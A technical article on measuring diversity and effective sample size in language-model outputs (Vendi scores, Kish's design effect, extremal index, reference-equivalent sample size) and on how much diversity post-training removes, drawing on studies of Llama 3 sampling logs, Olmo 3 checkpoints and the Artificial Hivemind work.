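Pasarkar and Dieng proved that if the similarity function allows only 0 and 1, the eigenvalues are the shares of the distinct outputs in the sample. The Vendi score then equals the Hill number of order 1. They used the theorem to define a Vendi score for every order, because the original score can overlook rare items. In one of their examples, the order-1 score was about 3 for a collection with four kinds of object, one of them very rare. For images from generative models, they recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 to measure diversity and infinite order to detect duplicates.

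According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), most measures of this type can be interpreted as an effective number of distinct elements or modes. That interpretation depends heavily on the similarity function. Suppose 100 outputs all differ, but an embedding model gives every pair a similarity of 0.5 because they all answer the same prompt. Their Vendi score is then about 19, and the order-2 version is about 4. If the similarity function gave every pair a similarity of 0, both scores would be 100. The score also cannot exceed the number of samples, so comparing two models requires the same number of samples from each.

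### Kish's design effect, for estimating an average

An effective sample size counts samples and always refers to a purpose, whereas Hill numbers and Vendi scores count outputs. The oldest version comes from surveys. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so five people from one household provide less information about a country than five from different households.

The intraclass correlation ρ measures how closely two members of the same group resemble each other. The variance of a sum of n answers consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times as large as a variance. The variance of the average is therefore 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be with independent answers. The statistician Leslie Kish called this factor the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size:

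n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, five answers are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and 100 are equivalent to 1.98. The effective sample size of one group never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however many answers the group contains.

When a researcher measures a model's accuracy on a benchmark, each problem acts like a household. Suppose a model solves half of all problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If one attempt at a randomly chosen problem is correct, the next attempt at it will probably be correct too, because the problem is probably an easy one. Two attempts at the same problem therefore have a correlation of ρ = 0.64. Every attempt is an independent draw from the model's output distribution for that problem, so the correlation exists only because the problem was chosen at random.

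Zhang and Martinez measured this effect with seven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, which judged ten times per item whether answers agreed with the reference. On the easier part of the benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Under one of the prompts, doubling the judgments to 20 would raise the most correlated model's effective sample size only from 1.116 to 1.123. The statistical model they fitted to these data gives each item its own probability of acceptance and treats the judgments as independent given that probability.

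### The importance-sampling version, for reweighting

Sometimes researchers have samples from one distribution and want an average under another. Importance sampling gives each sample a weight equal to its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. The effective sample size is then the number of samples from the target itself that would estimate the average equally well. Since that number is hard to compute, most people use an approximation based on the weights wᵢ after rescaling them to add up to one:

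n_eff ≈ 1/Σ wᵢ²

This is the inverse Simpson number of the weights. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) also gives the alternative 1/(largest wᵢ), which is the Hill number of infinite order, and *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) is about this connection. People confuse an effective number of outputs with an effective sample size partly because the formulas are identical.

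Suppose a base model gives one common answer a probability of 0.5 and all other answers a combined 0.5, and post-training changes these shares to 0.9 and 0.1 without changing the proportions among the other answers. A researcher draws 1,000 responses from the post-trained model to estimate an average over the base model's responses. The 900 common answers each get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the other 100 each get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. After rescaling these weights, the formula gives an effective sample size of 360.

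Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced the approximation to a 1992 derivation and found that it relies on so many assumptions that it is hard to consider even a reasonable approximation. One problem is that the true effective sample size depends on which average the researcher wants to estimate, but the formula contains only the weights.

The effective sample size estimated from a sample's weights can also be far too high, with nothing in the sample to show it, when the post-trained model has nearly stopped producing some answers. Suppose the base model gives a group of answers 1% of its probability and the post-trained model gives the group only one in a million. A sample of 1,000 from the post-trained model will almost certainly contain none of them. If the other answers have kept their relative proportions, all 1,000 weights are equal and the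 formula gives 1,000. The same calculation with the true probabilities gives about 10.

### The extremal index, for the maximum of dependent draws

Best-of-n uses the highest score in a sample, and a separate theory covers the maximum of dependent draws. It applies to sequences whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, such as daily temperatures in one season. Hot days cluster, so 90 summer days give fewer separate chances of a record than 90 independent days would.

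*Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) defines the extremal index, a number θ between 0 and 1, using a threshold so high that n draws exceed it τ times on average. If the draws are independent and n is large, the maximum stays below the threshold with probability e^(−τ). If they are dependent, the probability is often e^(−θτ). The maximum of n dependent draws then behaves like the maximum of about θn independent draws from the same distribution. In an example from *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021), extreme values typically come in groups of three and θ is 1/3, so the maximum of 900 draws behaves like the maximum of about 300 independent draws.

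Most texts describe θ as one divided by the average group size. Janßen and Segers (2022), in *Invariance properties of limiting point processes and applications to clusters of extremes*, show that this holds only if the average is taken over groups rather than over extreme values. If half of the groups contain one extreme value and half contain five, the average group has three members and θ is 1/3. But the group containing a randomly chosen extreme value has 4.3 members on average, because larger groups are more likely to be picked. *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) reports a counterexample even to the usual interpretation.

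Dependence can reduce the information a sample gives about an average without affecting the maximum. In a long Gaussian series where neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, n values are worth about n/3 independent ones for estimating the mean. The extremal index is still 1, because very high values in such a series hardly ever come in groups.

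Separate calls to a language model with the same prompt are independent draws, so θ is also 1. The index could matter when a model is given its own earlier outputs, but the theory requires behaviour that stays the same over time, which may not hold in that case. In *Ladders in Chaos*, translations produced one after another this way contained almost no duplicates at first, but in later rounds they repeated earlier translations more often than separate calls did.

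### Reference-equivalent sample size, for one event

A comparison between a base model and a post-trained one needs a different calculation. For a given event, such as a response that falls in a stated tail, how many base draws have the same chance of at least one hit as n draws from the post-trained model? Let p_base and p_post be the probabilities of the event in a single draw. The two chances are equal when (1 − p_base)^m = (1 − p_post)^n, and solving for m gives

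m = n × log(1 − p_post)/log(1 − p_base)

For rare events, this is very close to n × p_post/p_base. It is a rearrangement of the tail-reach formula and assumes only that the draws are independent.

Suppose a prompt asks for a proof. The probabilities in this example are invented. The base model produces a proof by an unusual geometric route once in 1,000 draws on average, and the post-trained model does so once in 20,000. For this kind of proof, 20,000 post-trained draws are equivalent to 1,000 base draws, and either sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The base model produces a complete proof in correct formal notation once in 100,000 draws, and the post-trained model does so once in 1,000. For this kind, the same 20,000 post-trained draws are equivalent to 2 million base draws. They are almost certain to contain at least one such proof, while 1,000 base draws have a 1% chance.

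No single exchange rate between the two models covers both events, because post-training lowers the probability of some outputs and raises that of others.

The two versions are related because the ratio p_post/p_base is the inverse of an importance weight. In the earlier example, the post-trained model gives the common answer a probability of 0.9, and the base model gives it 0.5. The table shows what 1,000 draws from that post-trained model are worth for different purposes.

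| Purpose | Worth of 1,000 draws |
|---|---|
| Estimating this model's average on this prompt | 1,000 |
| Estimating its average over many prompts, if ρ = 0.5 | about 2 per prompt |
| Estimating the base model's average on this prompt | about 360 base draws |
| Finding the maximum under this model | 1,000 |
| Finding a given rare answer from the remaining tenth | 200 base draws |

Measuring a reference-equivalent size requires estimates of both p_base and p_post. If 10,000 base draws contain ten hits, p_base is about 0.001. If 10,000 draws from the post-trained model contain none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0003 for p_post. The 10,000 post-trained draws are then equivalent to at most about 3,000 base draws, and possibly far fewer. This limit is itself uncertain because ten hits give only a rough estimate of p_base.

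### Ten thousand samples worth about two

*When More Sampling Hurts*, a June 2026 preprint by Bay and Yearick, applies Kish's formula to sampling logs that Brown and colleagues released. The logs cover 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 128 harder competition problems from MATH. For each problem, two post-trained Llama 3 models produced 10,000 solutions in separate attempts with the same prompt and settings.

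| Benchmark and model | Accuracy of one attempt | ρ | Worth of 10,000 samples | Coverage | Plurality vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.41 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 0.98 | not reported |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 0.98 | not reported |

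The fourth column is for estimating a model's accuracy on problems of this kind in general. For that purpose, 10,000 attempts at one problem give about as much information as one attempt at each of two different problems. The 1.28 million GSM8K samples from the smaller model are therefore equivalent to about 270 independent attempts, and the standard error of its estimated accuracy is about 2.6 percentage points. Treating all the samples as independent would give 0.04 points. Bay and Yearick recommend taking about two samples per problem and using the remaining samples on more problems. For a researcher interested only in these 128 problems, further samples keep improving the estimate for each one.

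The same samples were still very useful for finding correct answers. On MATH, a single attempt by the smaller model succeeds 27% of the time. With 10,000 attempts, the model solved 98% of the problems. It would have solved only 1 − 0.73², or 47%, if those attempts were equivalent to two independent ones for coverage as well.

Bay and Yearick explain how a high ρ and high coverage can occur together. Coverage is the average tail reach over all problems. For a given average success rate, differences in difficulty lower coverage, but it keeps rising with n as long as some unsolved problems have a success rate above zero. They also show that if success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of unsolved problems falls like a power of n. With the smaller model's average success rate and ρ on MATH, the beta distribution predicts coverage of 79% with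 100 samples and 94% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues measured 82.9% and 98.44%, so the beta distribution somewhat underestimates coverage here.

Coverage could be misleading if models reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Brown and colleagues checked by hand 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and found valid reasoning in over 90%. They also found that one of the 128 problems had a wrong answer key. It was the only problem the larger model never "solved", so the model's coverage was strictly 127 out of 128, or 0.99.

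Bay and Yearick also tested whether attempts at one fixed problem depend on one another. They used a log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct attempted each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, 256 times in each of five sessions. If attempts within a session were correlated, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance. The estimated within-session correlation for a fixed problem was about 0.0007. At face value, this makes 256 attempts at one problem worth about 217 independent ones. That loss is negligible compared with the effect of differences in difficulty between problems, which account for nearly all of the 0.401 correlation across the whole log.

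Bay and Yearick's measurements show that repeated attempts at a fixed problem are very nearly independent, although they open their argument by saying that attempts at one problem "are not n independent tries". The low effective sample sizes in the table come from comparing problems with one another.

### Why plurality voting stops improving

The MATH-500 log also contains the answers themselves. On the median problem, the 256 answers had an inverse Simpson number of about 13. At least one answer was correct on 88% of problems, but plurality voting chose a correct answer on only 45%. Voting reached that accuracy with about 64 samples and hardly improved with more.

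With many samples, voting almost always returns the model's most probable answer, so its accuracy levels off at the share of problems on which that answer is correct. Brown and colleagues give the same reason for the plateau in their voting results, where rare correct solutions did not change the most common answer.

On some problems, voting becomes less accurate with more samples. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.4, the correct answer with probability 0.3, and thirty other wrong answers with probability 0.01 each. A single sample is right 30% of the time. A vote among 100 samples is right about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right. But with just ten samples, the chance that at least one is correct is already 97%.

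The correct answer doesn't need a majority to win the vote, however. In the MATH-500 log, more than half of the attempts were correct on only 20% of problems, but voting succeeded on 45%. On the other problems where voting succeeded, the correct answer won with less than half of the votes because the remaining votes were split among many wrong answers.

According to Bay and Yearick, voting settles after a number of samples on the order of the inverse Simpson number. This is only a rough guide, because the margin between the two leading answers also matters. If two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the inverse Simpson number is about 2, but voting needs about 6,800 samples for the more common answer to win 95% of the time. The inverse Simpson number also doesn't indicate whether the winning answer is correct. Bay and Yearick predict that sampling settings that spread the answers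 more widely will raise the ceiling, but have not tested this.

They conclude that the bottleneck is now recognising a correct answer rather than generating one. That is a fair reading for these benchmarks, where coverage is 0.88 or higher, but it does not apply to tasks where thousands of samples contain no correct answer. The evidence comes entirely from logs of 2024 models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.2, on mathematics problems with short answers. All three models had been post-trained, so without a base model for comparison we can't tell from the logs how post-training changed ρ, coverage or the number of effective answers.

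### Which number answers a question about tails

For a single model and a stated tail, tail reach depends on n and p, and each independent call counts as one full sample. The relevant figure for comparing a post-trained model with its base model is the reference-equivalent size for that tail. Kish's formula and the importance-sampling version concern averages, to which a rare event may contribute almost nothing. The extremal index concerns extremes, but it compares dependent draws with independent draws from the same distribution, so it does not reflect the change in distribution that post-training causes.

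A low effective number of outputs barely constrains p, the probability that a single sample is a hit. Suppose two models each give one answer a probability of 0.9. One spreads the remaining tenth evenly over ten answers, and the other spreads it evenly over a million. The inverse Simpson number is 1.23 for both. If only one particular answer from the remaining tenth counts as a hit, 100 samples find it 63% of the time with the first model, but only about one in 100,000 sets of 100 samples finds it with the second. If any answer that was rare under the base model counts, the common answer may be among them, and then at least 90% of samples are hits.

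Concentration does limit p for a tail that excludes the most common answer. If that answer has probability m, p is at most 1 − m. With m = 0.9, p can be as high as 0.1, which would make at least one hit in 100 draws nearly certain. This limit alone would hold the chance of a hit in 1,000 samples to 63% only if the most common answer had a probability of 99.9%, which gives an inverse Simpson number of about 1.002. The effective number of answers on MATH-500 is 13, which is far higher.

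How well a Vendi score predicts best-of-n success also depends on the rule for sameness. Best-of-n is usually used to find rare, high-scoring outputs, such as programs that pass every test, while a Vendi score often compares embeddings. If a correct program differs from the usual wrong one by a single line, a sample containing both can still have a Vendi score close to one. A sample of programs in many different styles has a high Vendi score even if all of them mishandle lists of even length.

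## How much diversity post-training removes

Before 2023, the evidence that post-training makes language models repetitive was mostly anecdotes and a few tests in narrow settings. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model, to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 120,000 posts with summaries. They then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons to score the outputs. The SFT and RLHF models each wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs at temperature 1.

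Kirk and colleagues found that 16 summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT alone. A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. When the researchers compared one summary from each of many posts, the gap between the models was small, so most of the lost diversity was among answers to the same input.

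The reinforcement learning included a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. When Kirk and colleagues increased this penalty, both performance and diversity fell, although a stronger penalty should in principle have preserved more of the SFT model's diversity. They also tested models that follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect that their measures, designed for outputs of about a sentence, work poorly on long answers.

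The experiment starts from the SFT model, so it shows how much diversity RLHF removed but not how much SFT had removed from the base model. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* followed a series of models through each stage and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and finished outputs differently.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

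The April 2026 study of Olmo 3 by Karouzos and colleagues has the most detailed measurements of diversity from base model to finished assistant. They tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times at temperature 0.6. Their main measure of diversity is semantic distance, one minus the average similarity between the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt.

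One checkpoint is the base model, and the other twelve belong to three lines of training:

- **Think** (three checkpoints) learns to reason before answering. Its SFT data are reasoning traces from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL) follow.
- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) answers directly. It starts from the Think model after SFT and goes through a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, with the reasoning traces removed. It then has its own DPO and RL stages.
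- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) applies RL directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mix.

The researchers removed the reasoning traces before measuring, so the results describe only final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Retained at the end |
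|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line had lost 62% of the base model's semantic distance before its second round of SFT but only 38% afterward, so more training can bring back some variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to broader data and advise developers to collect demonstrations from more than one or two models. Their explanation is plausible, but the second round also changed the format of the answers and started from a model that had already collapsed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

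DPO then removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had less left. On average, RL had small effects in opposite directions on the two lines, but some tasks changed a lot. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the RL stage of Instruct removed 37% of the base model's semantic distance.

RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but most of its checkpoints also performed much like the base model. They solve 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, their stories beat the base model's about half the time, while stories from the finished Think and Instruct models beat the base model's 97% of the time. However, RL alone can reduce variety. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, three of the six RL-Zero checkpoints lost between 44%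 and 51% of the base model's semantic distance.

### Fewer meanings and more varied wording

Karouzos and colleagues also computed the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different outputs among the 16. The average score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The table shows the scores for seven of the tasks.

| Task | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
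| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Geometry (MATH) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Post-training reduces diversity most on tasks with many acceptable answers. On GSM8K, even the base model scores only 2.1, because correct solutions to an easy word problem resemble one another.

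Lexical variety, measured by the number of distinct word sequences, mostly held steady or rose. For Think's stories, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the finished models express nearly identical content in varied words. But the lexical measure pools the text of all 16 outputs, so a base model that repeats itself within a single story also scores low. Part of the rise may therefore come from less repetition within each response.

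They also conclude that on mathematics 16 samples have essentially no more semantic diversity than one. This is true of the embeddings, but it does not show that the other 15 samples are useless. On CRUXEval, a test in which the model predicts what a short program returns, the finished Instruct model has a Vendi score of 1.4, about the same as on mathematics. About 23% of its samples are correct, yet 76% of the problems have at least one correct answer among the 16. Here too, embeddings can fail to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

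### Removing the chain of thought

The Think model writes a chain of thought before each answer. If all those chains led to the same conclusion, the format might make the answers alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer immediately.

On twelve of the 15 tasks, the semantic distance of the finished Think model changed by less than 0.06 in either direction, and the average over those tasks hardly moved. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval. The study reports that no diversity came back on any task, but its own results for the three summarisation tasks contradict this:

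| Summaries of | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

On Reddit posts, the model without reasoning regained most of the lost semantic distance, but its summaries became worse, beating the reference summaries in 12.5% of comparisons, down from 38.2%. The extra variety may therefore be mostly poor summaries, so the result gives little hope of restoring useful variety this way. It does show that the format accounts for some of the collapse on some tasks.

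### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

A model that stops making mistakes becomes less varied, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right. That loss of variety doesn't matter when sampling for correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured semantic distance on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 outputs and among only the correct ones. If the distance among correct outputs falls as much as the distance among all outputs, the correct answers have become more alike. If it hardly falls, the overall loss of diversity comes mainly from the model making fewer errors.

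On GSM8K, for example, the distance among all outputs fell by 0.094 between the base model and the final Instruct model, and the distance among correct outputs fell by 0.061. About 65% of the loss therefore remains when only correct outputs are counted. The table shows this calculation for each task, along with the share stated in the study's text.

| Task | Fall among all outputs | Fall among correct outputs | Narrowing share, calculated | Narrowing share, as stated |
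|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 0.195 | 0.178 | 91% | 83% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.089 | 0.062 | 70% | 57–64% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.094 | 0.061 | 65% | 57–64% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.097 | 0.058 | 60% | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.222 | 0.138 | 62% | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.318 | 0.032 | 10% | under 10% |

Most of the differences between the last two columns are modest and may come from a different way of averaging, but the difference for MBPP is too large for that. The stated 38% equals 100% minus 62%, so the labels were probably swapped and 38% is the share of the loss due to removed errors. If so, most of the loss on MBPP is real narrowing.

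A comparison of program structure supports this. Karouzos and colleagues parsed the correct programs and measured how little their syntax trees overlap. On MBPP, the average distance fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct and 0.53 for Think, so the correct programs lost little structural variety.

The HumanEval result is the least reliable of the six. The distance among correct answers can only be measured on problems with at least two correct outputs, and the base model has few of these. In one of the study's tables, the base model solves 14% of the problems within 16 attempts, but another table gives its average accuracy as 18%, which is impossible if both use the same scoring. Every row of the table is also affected to some degree by differences in problem difficulty, because a strong model's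 figure includes harder problems than a weak model's.

Diversity over all outputs can rise even when diversity among correct outputs falls. In one RL-Zero checkpoint, trained for longer on code, about two thirds of the HumanEval programs are correct. The semantic distance over all its outputs is 0.439, slightly above the base model's 0.411, but among correct programs it is only 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model.

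Variety among correct answers seems to help with majority voting. On MATH algebra, Think without reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics are both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers are twice as far apart. A majority vote over 16 samples raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and Think's by 7. This is one pair of models, and the result of a vote also depends on how the wrong answers are spread.

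### What the sampling settings hide

All these figures come from models sampled at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. Temperatures below 1 make probable tokens more probable. Top-p then keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95, and discards the rest.

Together, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 remove more diversity than they seem to. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The temperature changes these to about 0.975 and 0.025. The first token alone now exceeds the top-p threshold, so top-p discards the second, which the model would otherwise have chosen one time in ten. When there are only two possible tokens, these settings remove any token with an original probability below about 15%.

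A response that needs even one discarded token has zero probability under these settings, so the Olmo figures give no information about such responses. The figures may also exaggerate the difference between models, because top-p removes more alternatives from a model that is confident about most tokens.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested the base model at its recommended temperature of 1, with a top-p of 0.7. Its average semantic distance was 0.368, compared with 0.323 at the study's settings, a small difference next to a 62% loss. But this test used a stricter top-p than the study and did not include any post-trained model, so the variety Think and Instruct would show at temperature 1 without truncation has not been measured.

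### Similarity within and between models

The Olmo study covers one family of 7-billion-parameter models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models and report 25 of them in detail. They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot and gave 100 of these to the models. Each model answered every question 50 times at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9.

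For 79% of the combinations of model and question, the average similarity between two answers exceeded 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The study did not compare models before and after post-training, so these figures don't measure how much post-training changed the answers.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add less variety than one would expect from the number of models.

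They also looked for clusters that mix models. For each question they pooled all 1,250 answers, picked the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if the models' answers didn't overlap at all. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that it would be about 22 if the models' answers were indistinguishable. The average falls well between the two, so the models overlap but are far from interchangeable.

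### How alike are two different ideas?

In 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the within-model measurement on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model wrote 50 metaphors about each of twelve topics. The average similarity was 0.805, so by this measure the newer models are about as repetitive as the older ones, at least when they write metaphors.

Their main objection is about what a similarity of 0.8 means. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a length and tone, all of which raise the score. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the comparison with unrelated questions as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. For a fairer baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. They used the original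 study's data and identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the text.

Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times that share, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some repetition therefore remains after the correction, but a score of 0.8 does not identify near-copies.

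The same problem affects the Vendi scores for Olmo 3. If 16 answers expressed 16 different ideas and every pair had a similarity of 0.7, their Vendi score would be only 3.9. The Olmo study used a different embedding model, which may give answers with different ideas a higher or lower similarity than this. Even so, the base model's score of 3.4 doesn't necessarily mean that its 16 outputs contained only three or four ideas. The fall from 3.4 to 1.8 is better evidence of lost diversity than either score alone.

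Counting ideas directly shows more clearly which are common and which are rare. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two visible groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 such metaphors from the 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river and the rest used 36 other images. In 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%, and the responses contained 144 different images.

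However, many of the rare images come from responses that list several metaphors. Among the 617 newer responses that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of images was 1.86, and 26 of the 37 images never appeared. Five of the 15 models wrote most of the lists. Some models may therefore lack the long tail seen in the pooled data, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model has one.

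People might also choose a river most of the time, since the comparison is very old. Neither study shows how far the models fall short of human variety. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from crowdworkers, but suspected that language models had written most of them and so did not use the set as a baseline.

### Sixteen samples and a one-in-a-thousand answer

Suppose the base model gives a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 draws on a given prompt. Sixteen draws have a 1.6% chance of including one, and the 50 draws in the Hivemind study have a 4.9% chance. If post-training made the answer ten times as likely, 16 draws would still fail to include one 85% of the time. If post-training made it ten times rarer, the chance of including one would fall from 1.6% to 0.16%, which nobody would notice. Even when none of the 16 draws includes the answer, its probability could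 be as high as 17% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The averages are just as insensitive to rare responses. If a tail holds 0.1% of the probability, only about one pair of samples in 500 includes a response from it. Removing the whole tail would change the average semantic distance by at most about 0.002, negligible next to the measured fall from 0.32 to 0.12. That fall comes almost entirely from answers that were fairly common under the base model. It could be the same whether post-training made a particular one-in-a-thousand answer a hundred times rarer or ten times more common.

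Pooling outputs across prompts helps measure how often a rare feature occurs on average. With 500 prompts, the Olmo study has 8,000 outputs per model for a typical task. If a feature such as a story told by an animal occurs in one base-model output per 1,000, those outputs should contain about eight examples. A model that produces it ten times less often should give about one. Counting the examples could reveal that change, although top-p may have removed some of them from both samples. But the average can stay the same while the feature disappears on some prompts and becomes more common on others. Showing that an answer's probability on a single prompt is below one in a thousand still takes about 3,000 draws without that answer, by the rule of three.

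## How post-training changes the probability of rare outputs

Sixteen samples can't show whether post-training made a one-in-a-thousand response rarer or more common. For some training methods, though, we can calculate the output distribution that the method aims for, and therefore the new probability of any response.

### Reward with a penalty for leaving the starting model

Reinforcement learning (RL) for language models often maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence from the starting model multiplied by a number β, which sets its strength. For one prompt, let p₀(y) be the starting probability of a response y, and r(y) its reward. The best output distribution under this objective is

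p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that p* is the only optimum. For any distribution q, the objective equals β log Z − β × KL(q, p*). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero when q equals p* and positive otherwise. Physicists call p* the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered results from control theory. Direct preference optimisation is designed to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model.

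Dividing the formula for one response a by the formula for another response b removes Z:

p*(a)/p*(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their starting probability ratio. If one response's reward is 5β lower than another's, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of e^5, or about 150. Because the exponential is always positive, a response with a finite reward has zero probability after training only if it had zero probability before, and in that case no reward can raise it.

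The table applies the formula to an invented prompt with β = 0.1.

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common answer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.939 |
| All ordinary answers together | 0.499 | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| One rare, excellent answer | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.014 |

In this example, post-training reduces diversity: the common answer now makes up 94% of responses, and the ordinary answers are about one-eleventh as likely as before. But the rare answer is 14 times as likely, which raises the chance that 100 samples include it from 10% to 75%.

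When an automatic checker gives 1 to correct responses and 0 to the rest, the probability of every correct response grows by the same factor. If a tenth of the starting model's responses are correct and the penalty is weak, each correct response becomes nearly ten times as likely, however unusual it is. The exact optimum therefore never makes a correct response less likely or lowers pass@k. It also leaves the mix of correct answers to a given problem unchanged, so when training narrows that mix, something other than the optimum must be the cause.

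### When raters prefer familiar text

Human raters may prefer text that reads as familiar, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call typicality bias. They use the base model's log-probability as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as true quality plus a bias of strength α:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p₀(y)

Inside the exponential, the bias term becomes exp((α/β) log p₀(y)), which is p₀(y) to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the p₀(y) already in the formula gives

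p*(y) = p₀(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β) / Z, with γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers of equal quality, training now raises every probability ratio to the power γ. If α equals β, then γ is 2, so a ratio of 10:1 becomes 100:1 and a ratio of 1,000:1 becomes 1,000,000:1. The rarest answers therefore lose the most. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 0.5 and 500 equally good answers 0.001 each. At γ = 2, training raises the common answer to 99.8% and lowers each of the others to about 1 in 250,000. A thousand draws would contain about two of the less common answers instead of 500. An answer that starts 1,000 times less likely than another would need a true reward 6.9α higher to keep its original odds.

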